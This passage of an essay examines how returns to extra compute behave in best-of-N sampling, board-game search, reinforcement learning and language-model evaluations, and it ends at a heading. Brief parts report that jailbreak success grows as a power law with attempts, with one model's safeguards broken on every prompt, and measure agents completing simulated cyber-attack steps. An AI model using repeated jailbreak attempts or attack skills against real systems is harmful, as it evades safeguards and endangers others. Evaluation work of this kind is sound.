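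Jones replied that people can dismiss most bad combinations immediately. The economist George Akerlof is said to have compared them to "chicken ice cream". Chess grandmasters often find the best move despite the huge number of possible continuations, and research teams have grown larger, which may help them evaluate more complicated combinations. If an AI could rule out bad ideas this quickly, its returns could be much better than logarithmic. That ability is an assumption of the model, though, and more processors would not directly provide it.

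The two models predict different patent histories because of a theorem that Jones proved. After *K* independent draws from any continuous distribution, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/*K*. If a town with no seasons or trends in its weather has measured its temperature on 1,000 days, tomorrow has about one chance in 1,000 of setting a record. On average, the first thousand draws contain about 7.5 records and the first million only about 14.4. The shape of the distribution's tail affects only the size of the records. With an exponential tail, each record adds the same amount on average, while with a Pareto tail, each multiplies the previous best by the same average factor.

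Kortum's model therefore needs only a constant flow of patents, each a large improvement. Jones's needs a rising flow, because each improvement is small relative to what came before. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's model. By 2019 they were receiving 186,000 a year, and foreign inventors received even more. Patenting had already grown between 1950 and 1990 in 121 of 129 technology classes. Changes in patent law may explain part of the later rise, but the number of academic papers published each year has also grown, by 3.3 to 4.4 per cent a year since 1970.

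Jones concluded that the evidence seems to favour thin tails, although he said none of these measures is perfect. "Breakthrough" patents, which other economists identified from their text, rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century but stayed fairly flat from 1950 to 1980. This is modest support for logarithmic returns to each draw across a whole economy. The distribution of plans that one AI samples for one factory could have a different tail.

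### Changing the assumptions

Nobel (2020) notes in *Subadditivity, Bounds on Expected Maxima* that the ceiling on the best of *N* holds even when the samples aren't independent. But if the samples resemble each other, the best of them can fall far below it. Suppose half the variance in the factory plans' savings comes from something they all share, such as the same guess about gas prices. The best of a million plans then saves about £134,000 on average instead of £149,000, which is about what the best of 2,000 independent plans would save. Asking for varied plans can recover some of this loss, but variety alone can't lift the result above the ceiling.

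The ceiling applies only if the generator is fixed, meaning that every sample comes from the same distribution. Suppose the factory owner instead asks for a thousand plans, picks the best, asks for a thousand variations on it, and repeats. If each set of variations is centred on the plan it started from and spreads as widely as the first set, every round adds about £32,000. After ten rounds, the best plan saves about £424,000, compared with about £139,000 for the best plan from a single batch of 10,000.

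These rounds have to happen in order. Extra processors can make each round larger, but a million plans per round instead of a thousand would raise the gain only from £32,000 to £49,000. A thousand times more compute would make progress about 50 per cent faster. Returns to parallel compute can therefore be small even when the generator isn't fixed, because the gain from each round still grows slowly with the number of plans.

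It is also generous to assume steady gains from every round, since the easiest savings usually come first. If the second round gains half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, ten rounds gain 2.9 times as much as the first alone and a hundred rounds gain 5.2 times as much, so the total again grows logarithmically. Oved and colleagues also found that evolutionary search had only a small lead over independent sampling on most tasks, which is another reason for caution. A developer can also improve the generator itself by training it on the best answers it has found, as the makers of some Go programs have done.

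The best-of-*N* figures also assume a perfect checker. If the checker's ratings correlate at 0.5 with the true savings, and both follow bell curves, the plan it picks from a million saves about £124,000 on average. A perfect checker would do slightly better with only a hundred plans. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* describes a related effect, in which the chance that the same candidate comes top on two imperfectly correlated measures falls towards zero as the number of candidates grows. The top candidate on one measure is still usually well above average on the other, so a mediocre checker is better than none.

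### How the same search can have linear and logarithmic returns

The search for van routes had linear returns in time and logarithmic returns in quality. To see how the two fit together for any tail, suppose *P* processors each draw *T* samples, and *p*(*q*) is the chance that one sample has a quality of at least *q*. By Jones's theorem, the best quality they find is usually close to the value of *q* for which

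*P* × *T* × *p*(*q*) = 1

If *q* is fixed, so is *p*(*q*), and multiplying *P* by a thousand divides *T* by a thousand. Returns in time are therefore linear for any tail. If *T* is fixed instead, multiplying *P* by a thousand divides *p*(*q*) by a thousand, so the search reaches answers that are a thousand times rarer. How much better those answers are depends on the tail. With an exponential tail, each thousandfold increase in *P* improves quality by the same amount, so returns in quality are logarithmic.

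Suppose each processor produces one factory plan a second. A plan that saves £150,000 turns up once in about 3.5 million attempts, so one processor needs about 40 days on average to find it and a thousand need about 58 minutes. But if the owner has one hour, the best plan from one processor saves about £136,000 on average, and the best from a thousand saves about £151,000. An owner who must save £150,000 to keep the factory open will value the extra processors far more than one who just wants a lower bill.

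Tasks with a clear pass mark are closer to the first case. Once Lean has accepted one proof of a theorem, no more are needed to establish it, so what matters is how soon the first one is found. Designing a better engine or a better AI is closer to the second case, because there is always a higher standard to aim for.

With a thousand times more processors, a laboratory could finish a fixed list of problems up to a thousand times sooner. But if each new problem needed an answer a thousand times rarer than the last, the same increase in processors would let the laboratory solve only one more problem in the time each used to take. Problems on a real list vary in difficulty, and researchers have measured how the share that language models solve changes as the number of attempts increases.

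## What do chess, Go and Hex show about returns to search?

Researchers have measured the effect of extra search longest in board games, because they can play two copies of a program against each other, give one twice the computing time and count the results. Those results are hard to interpret because the usual measure of playing strength is itself logarithmic, and draws distort it.

### How the Elo scale works

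The physicist Arpad Elo devised the scale that chess players use for their ratings. A player's score is the number of wins plus half the number of draws. If one player's rating is *D* points above another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

| Rating gap | Expected score | Odds |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 57% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 120 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
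| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |

Elo is a logarithmic scale on which each 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. If a program gains the same number of points from every doubling of compute, its returns are logarithmic in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow as a power of compute. At 120 points per doubling, the odds about double whenever compute does.

### Eighteen years of self-play and after

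Chess programs look ahead in plies, or single moves by one side. Each extra ply multiplies the number of positions to examine, so if each ply adds the same amount of playing strength, each multiplication of compute by a fixed factor also adds roughly the same amount.

*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collects the early measurements. In 1982 Thompson had copies of Belle, then the world computer chess champion, play each other at search depths of 3 to 8 plies. Each extra ply added 246 rating points on average, with no sign of shrinking gains. In 1994 Mysliwietz varied the number of processors running the program Zugzwang and found that each doubling of speed added 109 points, a gain that did not shrink over nine doublings. This is close to a doubling of the odds of winning for each doubling of compute, and the extra compute came from processors working in parallel.

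Heinz didn't trust these numbers because Thompson had played 20 games per match and Mysliwietz 50, while he calculated that at least 1,000 were necessary to detect diminishing returns. He therefore had the commercial program Fritz 6 play 14,650 games in which one copy always looked one ply further ahead than the other. Looking 7 plies ahead instead of 6 added 169 points, but looking 12 ahead instead of 11 added only 84.

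Hobbyists later found the same decline when they doubled the thinking time instead of adding a ply. In *Doubling of time control*, TalkChess forum user fastgm ran Komodo 9.3 through eight doublings, which gained it 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 rating points. The web page *time odds matches* (2021) compared eleven programs over four doublings, from one second per move to sixteen. Stockfish 14, the strongest, gained between 15 and 38 points from each doubling. Fruit 2.1, rated about 1,000 points lower, gained between 112 and 124, and its gains barely shrank.

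By March 2026, Blass had claimed in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that the top chess programs gain almost nothing from doubled speed. He gave no measurements, but the gains from doubling do trend downward on the usual rating scale.

### How much of the decline comes from draws

*Time handicap tournament. LC0 and SF11* (mmt, 2020) reports a 200-game match in which a copy of Leela Chess Zero with twice the thinking time won 30 games, lost 2 and drew 168. This result is worth only 49 Elo points, because every draw pulls the score towards 50 per cent.

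Strong players draw more often, so the gain in Elo can shrink even if extra search finds better moves as often as before. In the Fritz experiment, draws rose from 30 per cent of games at the shallowest depths to 52 per cent at the deepest. The deeper copy won less often, while its losses stayed at about 11 per cent of games. Its wins per loss fell from 4.2 to 3.0, so draws don't account for the whole decline in Elo gain.

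Adam Hair separated the two effects for another program, Gaviota, in the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*. He let it examine a fixed number of positions per move, and then twice as many. As the number of positions rose from 2,000 to 128,000, the gain from doubling fell from 194 Elo points to 124. When he left draws out of the calculation, the gain fell only from 265 to 245.

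Gaviota was far weaker than today's best programs. The most useful numbers for those are in *Useful data*, a page on the Stockfish project's wiki. Stockfish 17 played tens of thousands of games against the older Stockfish 14, which had up to eight times as much time. The testers used both balanced openings and unbalanced ones, which give one side a clear advantage and so produce fewer draws. They also calculated a measure based on pairs of games, in which the programs play the same opening once from each side. They left out tied pairs and counted a pair double if one program won both games. Each 100 points on the measure is a tenfold change in the resulting ratio of pairs won to pairs lost.

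The table gives the average gain for each doubling of Stockfish 14's time. Its opponent had 10 seconds per game in the first two rows and 60 seconds in the last two, plus a small allowance per move.

| Stockfish 14's time per game | Elo, balanced openings | Elo, unbalanced openings | Pair measure, balanced openings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 to 40 seconds | 49 | 62 | 66 |
| 40 to 80 seconds | 26 | 59 | 61 |
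| 60 to 240 seconds | 26 | 38 | 52 |
| 240 to 480 seconds | 12 | 42 | 53 |

Rows are comparable only within a column. With balanced openings, the Elo gain falls by three-quarters from the top row to the bottom, while the pair measure falls by a fifth. Most of the apparent drop in returns at the highest level of chess therefore comes from draws, though a smaller decline remains without them. The ratio of wins to losses falls slightly with more time in both Hair's figures and Stockfish's, although a commenter in *Stockfish and Dragon time odds matches* had suggested it might grow.

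Draws distort the measurement, but they also reflect a real limit on search. If a position is a draw with best play, search can't find a winning move because none exists. *SMP SF Formula* describes a short match in which Stockfish 14.1 running on 60 processor threads beat the same program on one thread 6 times, drew 60 games and lost none. The other 59 threads were very useful for a player who only needed to avoid defeat, but of little use to one who had to win every game.

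The Stockfish tests also show how well chess search divides among processors. In an older test, using eight threads instead of one added 179 points, while giving one thread eight times as long added 218, so splitting the work lost about a fifth of the gain. In newer tests with a small search budget, 64 threads had to examine about twice as many positions as one thread to play equally well. The loss shrinks as the budget grows. By extrapolation, the wiki suggests that more than 300 threads could work at 80 per cent efficiency or better in long tournament games.

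Extra thinking time can also make up for a worse program. Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in the quick games, and about 16 times as long in the slower ones. The software improvements were worth more when both programs had longer to think.

### Training on the results of search

Running a thousand times more search on one copy of Stockfish doesn't change how it evaluates positions, just as drawing more samples in best-of-*N* doesn't change the generator. The main reply to the argument for logarithmic returns is that a program can learn from its own searches, so that its next search starts with better candidate moves.

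*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched and 3,055 when its neural network chose moves without looking ahead. The 2,130-point gain from search implies odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of the searching version, which is too lopsided to check by playing the two against each other.

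AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, used a great deal of search and was rated 3,144. Two years later, a network that didn't search at all was rated almost as high. Training had given the network much of the benefit of search.

One round of the process works like this, with invented percentages:

1. The network looks at a position and gives each legal move a probability, say 60 per cent for move A and 5 per cent for move B. It also estimates the chance of winning.
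2. The program looks ahead from that position 1,600 times, starting mostly with the moves the network favours. A turns out to allow a strong reply and B doesn't, so by the end 70 per cent of the look-aheads have gone through B.
3. The program chooses its move in line with those shares. It plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first guess in that position moves towards 70 per cent for B, and its estimate of winning moves towards the actual result.
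5. The adjusted network guides the searches in the next games. Since B is now among its first suggestions, more of the 1,600 look-aheads can go into finding something better than B.

This is a small working example of what Yudkowsky called cognitive reinvestment. It depends on two things that Go provides automatically. The rules determine the winner of every finished game, so errors in the network's estimates can't accumulate unchecked. The program can also play as many games as its processors allow, always against an opponent of its own strength.

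Self-play can generate unlimited games in principle, but a small budget may produce too few in practice. *Efficient Thinking* (Alsakka, 2026) used a small chess network and two desktop computers. Without further training, a search of 800 look-aheads raised the network's rating by 286 points, and each further doubling up to 12,800 added another 46 to 64. But self-play did not improve the network beyond the level it had reached by learning from Stockfish's evaluations. One variant seemed to gain 47 points, but in a 400-game rematch it came out weaker than before. The work is self-published, and its ratings may be off by about 100 points. Alsakka presents the failure as a finding about small budgets, since AlphaGo Zero had succeeded with far larger ones.

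### What the loop costs in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones (not the economist whose recipe model appeared earlier) measured how much strength this loop produces for a given amount of compute. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Hex can't end in a draw, which removes the main difficulty with the chess results.

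Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, DeepMind's more general version of AlphaGo Zero. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and the networks varied in size and length of training. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks and had them play about 700 million games against each other. The existing program MoHex can play perfectly on boards of up to 9 × 9, so he could compare each snapshot with perfect play as well as with the other snapshots.

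On every board, the best Elo rating available for a given amount of training compute started at the level of random play, then rose linearly with the logarithm of compute until it levelled off at perfect play. During the rise, each tenfold increase in compute added 500 Elo points, which multiplies the odds of winning by about 18. A player trained with twice its opponent's compute therefore wins about 70 per cent of games, which Jones rounds to two-thirds.

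A much simpler game produces almost the same result, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out to Jones. Each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two times in three, whatever distribution the numbers come from. Jones suggested that perhaps each Hex program in effect has a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and the program with the better strategy wins. He said he would treat the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

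Even if this is a coincidence, it clears up part of the dispute about logarithmic returns. The best of *N* random numbers may improve only slowly as *N* grows, but the odds that it beats a fixed rival rise in proportion to *N*. Someone who only wants to win therefore sees no diminishing returns until they are nearly certain to win.

Jones's compute figures cover training by self-play, so his straight line of Elo against the logarithm of compute already includes the benefit of feeding search results back into the network. That feedback kept Elo rising until play was perfect, but didn't make it rise faster than this line. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago, and that the curves are power laws when expressed as playing strength instead of Elo.

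Training larger networks raised playing strength further than search alone. When Jones varied how many positions a trained network examined per move, from 1 to 512, its rating rose and then levelled off. Each network's rating also levelled off during training, and further gains required a larger network.

Training and search could partly replace each other. On the 9 × 9 board, a network with ten times more training needed about 15 times less search per move to play equally well, until it needed no look-ahead. Training is done once but search is repeated for every move, so which uses less compute overall depends on how often the program will play. The rate of exchange surprised Jones, who had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength. His explanation was that a search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it across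 all of them.

### Does the loop work for language models?

Developers train language models in a similar way, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to the rewards it earns. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this training enables a model to solve new problems or mainly makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve by luck.

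Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They measured models' coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* samples is right, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them with enough samples.

Training can save a great deal of compute on one problem while making another harder to solve. Suppose a model solves each of two problems once in 100 attempts. After training, it solves the first 60 times in 100 but the second only once in 10,000. With a single attempt at each problem, the trained model is far ahead. With 1,000 attempts at each, the untrained model almost certainly solves both, while the trained one has about a 10 per cent chance of solving the second.

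Two replies from the same year dispute how general this is. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Wen and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, questioned the measure, because an untrained model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. When they counted only answers with sound reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead even with many samples.

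The idea of an "already reachable" answer is also less clear than it sounds. A Go network that starts by playing at random gives every legal move some chance, so every brilliant game is reachable from the beginning. In that sense, AlphaGo Zero's training only made reachable moves more likely, yet the result was stronger than any human player. Training works only if successes are common enough for it to find. Every AlphaGo Zero game had a winner, even between two very bad players, but a language model that fails a hard problem in all thousand attempts gets no reward to learn from.

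Yue and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that the training they examined narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. It is weaker evidence about longer training, particularly training that moves to harder problems as the model improves.

### Where games differ from other work

A single graphics card could play about 1,000 of Jones's evaluation games per second, and each simulated game was just as informative as a real one. But when checking an answer requires a laboratory experiment or a simulation with loopholes, the loop of searching and then training on the results can't run faster than reliable results arrive.

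The rules of a game also stay the same. The best move in a given position was the same in AlphaGo Zero's last week of training as in its first, so nothing it learned correctly went out of date. A company's pricing plan, however, changes what its competitors do, so last year's best plan may be a poor example to train on.

Chess can also understate the returns to search. Programs near the top gain few points partly because they are running out of games they can win, and search might keep helping for longer in a field with no such limit on performance. It is also unclear how high the limit is. Kai Laskos, a regular contributor to *Doubling of time control*, once estimated the rating at which extra time would stop helping Komodo. He later withdrew such general claims because the figure depends on the openings and the opponents. He pointed out that a program with a complete table of perfect moves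 could rate below an imperfect one that was better at luring weak opponents into mistakes.

In Hex, perfect play is an exact upper limit on skill, but reaching it takes much more compute as the board grows. Each extra row and column widened the gap between random and perfect play by 500 Elo points and multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. A thousand times more compute is therefore enough for perfect play on a board only three or four rows and columns larger.

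## What do language models gain from thousands of attempts and larger budgets?

In Hex, the size of the board shows roughly how much compute perfect play will take. Problems given to language models vary just as much in difficulty, but they have no comparable measure of it. Researchers therefore collect dozens or hundreds of problems into a benchmark, let a model try each one many times, and track how many it has solved as the attempts add up.

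In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let models make up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem. The models are long out of date, but because they are weak, the effect of repeated attempts is easy to see.

The problems were math word problems at two levels of difficulty, statements to prove in Lean, programming contest questions, and real software bugs from the code-sharing site GitHub. Each attempt to fix a bug is a long exchange between the model and its tools, so the team stopped at 250 attempts per bug.

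| Model | Problems | Solved with one attempt | Coverage | Attempts |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | Software faults | 15.9% | 56% | 250 |
| Pythia-160M | Harder word problems | 0.27% | 57% | 10,000 |
| Gemma-2B | Programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% | 10,000 |

With 250 attempts, a much weaker model solved more of the software faults than the best system of the time, which solved 43 per cent with one attempt. Pythia-160M's 57 per cent is less trustworthy because the team checked only the final answers to word problems. As Wen and colleagues later objected, a tiny model may reach some of those answers by faulty reasoning. No model in the Pythia family solved any contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts.

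Coverage counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct, which is useful only if someone can identify the correct sample. Tests can do that for programs, and Lean can do it for proofs. For word problems, Brown and colleagues tried a vote among the samples and a reward model, a second model trained to score answers. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent, but the accuracy of the best of these selection methods rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. Both stopped gaining much at around 100 samples because they couldn't find the rare correct answers among so many wrong ones.

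Coverage often rose by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in samples, over several orders of magnitude. Plotted against the number of samples on a logarithmic axis, the curves for models from the same family had nearly the same shape but were shifted sideways. This shift means that a smaller model needs a fixed multiple of a larger model's samples to reach the same coverage. If it needs 100 samples to match one from the larger model, it needs roughly 1,000 to match ten.

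### From one problem to a whole benchmark

On a single problem, extra attempts quickly raise the chance of success. If *p* is again the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which falls exponentially as *k* grows. Coverage of a whole benchmark improves much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found both patterns in Pythia models' results on 128 word problems. The failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, while the average over all 128 followed a power law. They found the same patterns in jailbreaking, in which an attacker varies a forbidden request until an AI system complies.

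This happens because *p* differs between problems and is tiny for many of them. Suppose half the problems on a benchmark have a *p* below one in 10, a quarter below one in 100, an eighth below one in 1,000, and so on. After *k* attempts, the model has solved nearly every problem with *p* well above 1/*k* and hardly any with *p* well below it. Making ten times as many attempts therefore roughly halves the number of unsolved problems. Since 10^(−0.3) is about one half, the unsolved share is roughly proportional to *k*^(−0.3).

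| Attempts at each problem | Chance that a problem with *p* = 1% is unsolved | Share of the benchmark unsolved |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 99% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 44% |
| 100 | 37% | 22.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 11.3% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 5.7% |

Successive tenfold increases in attempts add about 33, 22, 11 and 6 percentage points to the share of problems solved. These gains shrink even though each increase removes about half of the problems still unsolved. Progress on the unsolved problems is still slow, because each halving takes ten times the compute. Reducing the unsolved share from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would take about 2,150 times as many attempts.

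Schaeffer and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that the connection works in both directions. If the share of problems with a success rate below *x* is proportional to *x*^*b* for very small *x*, then the unsolved share falls as *k*^(−*b*) when *k* is large. If the unsolved share falls that way, the success rates must have that distribution. (Their formula uses the negative logarithm of coverage, which nearly equals the unsolved share once that share is small.)

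This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception. Attackers broke through its defences on every prompt within the allowed number of attempts. None of the prompts was nearly impossible, so the attackers' failure rate fell faster than any power law.

A coverage curve therefore depends on the problems chosen for the benchmark as well as on the model. If the benchmark included equal numbers of problems in each tenfold band of difficulty, the curve would follow Cotton-Barratt's law of logarithmic returns until the hardest band ran out.

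The proof also gives developers a way to predict coverage for a large number of samples, by estimating the distribution of success rates from a modest number. In tests on artificial data, this took 100 to 10,000 times less compute than fitting a curve directly to the same accuracy. The prediction still depends on an estimate of how small the success rates are for problems that no sample solved.

### Longer attempts

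Extra compute can also allow a longer attempt, which matters when later steps depend on earlier ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the effect of longer attempts with agents, language models that can use tools such as a command line. It gives an agent a budget of tokens and records how much the agent achieves before the tokens run out.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tests seven models on two simulated computer networks, using a 32-step attack on a company and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose with the logarithm of the token budget, and AISI saw no plateau. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent.

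Better models made a larger difference. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps of the company attack, while Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8, nearly six times as many.

AISI also tested agents on a collection of narrower security tasks. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. When AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, agents solved another 8 per cent or so of the tasks. Even then, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so the budgets were large only compared with those of earlier tests.

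Older models gained less from the extra tokens, and many levelled off quickly because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. The return on compute therefore improved as the models did. AISI warned that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, and that other kinds of task might give different results.

These straight lines resemble the diminishing returns in Sourbut's model, but they may partly reflect how long the tasks are. AISI's *More compute, more capability* took 78 security tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each task with the time a skilled person would need. The tokens rose as roughly the 0.7 to 1.0 power of human time, so a task ten times as long took roughly five to ten times as many tokens. An agent limited to 10 million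 tokens can't finish work that takes 30 million, however capable it is, so each larger budget lets it finish another group of longer tasks.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs. AI systems may be doing larger jobs, which would also cost more if a person did them, or they may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same job. Paying ten times as much is evidence of diminishing returns if it only gets the same job right slightly more often, but not if the job is ten times as long.

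AISI's estimates of task length show how much the choice of measure matters. It estimated the length of the security tasks that the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time, again measured by how long they take a human. Raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14. Tasks became seven times as long with twenty times the compute, which would be a power law with an exponent of about 0.65. That is far better than a logarithmic return, but it is based on only two budgets, and human time is a rough measure of difficulty.

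### Where the curves flatten

AISI's straight-line trends do not hold for every kind of work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) combined AISI's security results with new tests on five other benchmarks. The researchers ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with budgets far above the limits testers often use.

The table shows the average gain from raising the usual limit to the new one. Where testers use a range of limits, the starting point is the highest. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, assuming performance rose steadily between the two limits.

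| Benchmark | Increase in token limit | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
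| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small, but the increase in budget was also small, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, by contrast, using 600 times as many tokens added almost nothing. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the team used only twelve of its problems and the gain varied widely between models.

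A curve can flatten because models stop producing new answers before they use up their token budget. Each run allowed up to 999 submissions but ended early if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. When models received no feedback, 92 to 100 per cent of runs ended this way on every benchmark except TerminalBench. Starting fresh could still help when continuing a run didn't. Splitting the budget among ten separate runs raised the share of HealthBench questions with at least one sufficiently good answer from 50 to 78 per cent.

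The team also tested telling models whether each submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, submissions after the first added 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

Feedback on an exam question works much like the bicycle lock, because a model can keep guessing until a guess is marked correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, much of the models' gain came from many short attempts. Few people who need an expert's answer can check guesses this way. Even without feedback, a model got credit if any of its submissions was correct, so it didn't have to pick out the right one. Scores on most benchmarks were lower when only the first or last submission in each run counted.

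Ruiloba Portilla (2026) reads the evidence more pessimistically in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. In his data, performance levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens for models from every period he examined. He wrote the paper as a fellow with MIRI's Technical Governance Team, though it doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's views. The team has proposed an international agreement to limit the compute used to train AI models. Such a limit would achieve little if developers could make up for less training by running their models for longer.

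Part of the disagreement with AISI is only about what "diminishing returns" means, because a logarithmic curve has diminishing returns per token even if it never levels off.

The plateaus probably result largely from how Ruiloba Portilla drew his curves. AISI followed the same model as its budget grew, whereas he grouped published results by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten highest-scoring models in each group, so different models could appear at different points on one curve. For example, a strong model might score 80 per cent with a million tokens and be capable of 90 per cent with ten million, but nobody has tested it with the larger budget. If the only models that used ten million tokens are weaker and score 75 per cent, the curve falls, even though more compute would have helped the strong model.

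AISI's method favours the opposite result, because its curves count a task as solved from the first success onwards and so can flatten but never fall. The tests also differ. Ruiloba Portilla's included short questions in science and competition mathematics, on which a model may have little useful work left after a few thousand tokens. AISI's security tasks give an agent plenty to do and let it see whether each step worked.

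His results and AISI's agree that newer models can make use of larger budgets. On most of the benchmarks he examined, the number of tokens at which scores peaked has grown over time. Because the plateau moves with each generation of models, it is a poor estimate of where a superintelligence would stop gaining.

### Open problems at $300 each

Most of these benchmarks have known answers, but the research organisation Epoch AI has built one from mathematical problems that nobody had solved. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues the many hundreds of problems Erdős posed, chose these as especially interesting and difficult. To solve one, an AI system must write a proof or disproof that the proof checker Lean accepts, so it is clear which attempts succeeded.

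Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets and different setups. The table covers all attempts, including those in the original test.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
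|---|---:|---:|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

Erdős's Problem 1 dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest of his problems that was still open. The problem is how tightly a set of whole numbers can be packed if no two different selections from it may have the same sum. Astra showed that the numbers can be packed more tightly than Erdős had conjectured.

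The original test cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, so the additional $200,000 brought three more solutions at about $67,000 each. This suggests steeply diminishing returns, but only loosely, because some of the money went on repeating problems Astra had already solved, and Epoch AI didn't try every problem equally often or with the same setup.

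Astra succeeded on every attempt at two problems and on none of its 172 attempts at 56 others. If each of those 56 had offered a one-in-ten chance per attempt, about 17 attempts would have succeeded, so the chance must be much smaller for most of them. We can't tell from two to five failures on a problem whether its chance is one in a hundred or one in a billion, but the value of a thousand more attempts depends on which it is.

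In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom argued that spending more produces more solutions, because four of the solutions cost over $300 and two of the problems were solved in only one of three attempts. An accident in the original test supports their argument. Astra's prices weren't yet public, so the team had calculated its spending using another model's lower prices, and the attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually used $545 to $572. Astra solved problem 1 for $405 during that run, but the team later excluded the solution because it exceeded the limit. Nearly doubling the limit would therefore have raised the count from two solutions to three. Adamczewski and Bloom called for a systematic study of how the number of solutions grows with the budget and the number of attempts.

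Some of the compute also goes to translating proofs into Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved a different Erdős problem, its written proof took 18 pages, but the later Lean version had 1.2 million lines of code. Most of those lines proved established mathematics that Lean's library lacked. A system might find a correct argument for $100 and then run out of money before finishing a translation that Lean could check.

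By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. So some of the problems that Astra had failed to solve in all of Epoch AI's attempts were solvable. But AI companies had disclosed little about the compute behind their earlier mathematical results, and without such figures outsiders can't tell how much of the progress came from a better model and how much from a larger search.

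### More samples or a better model?

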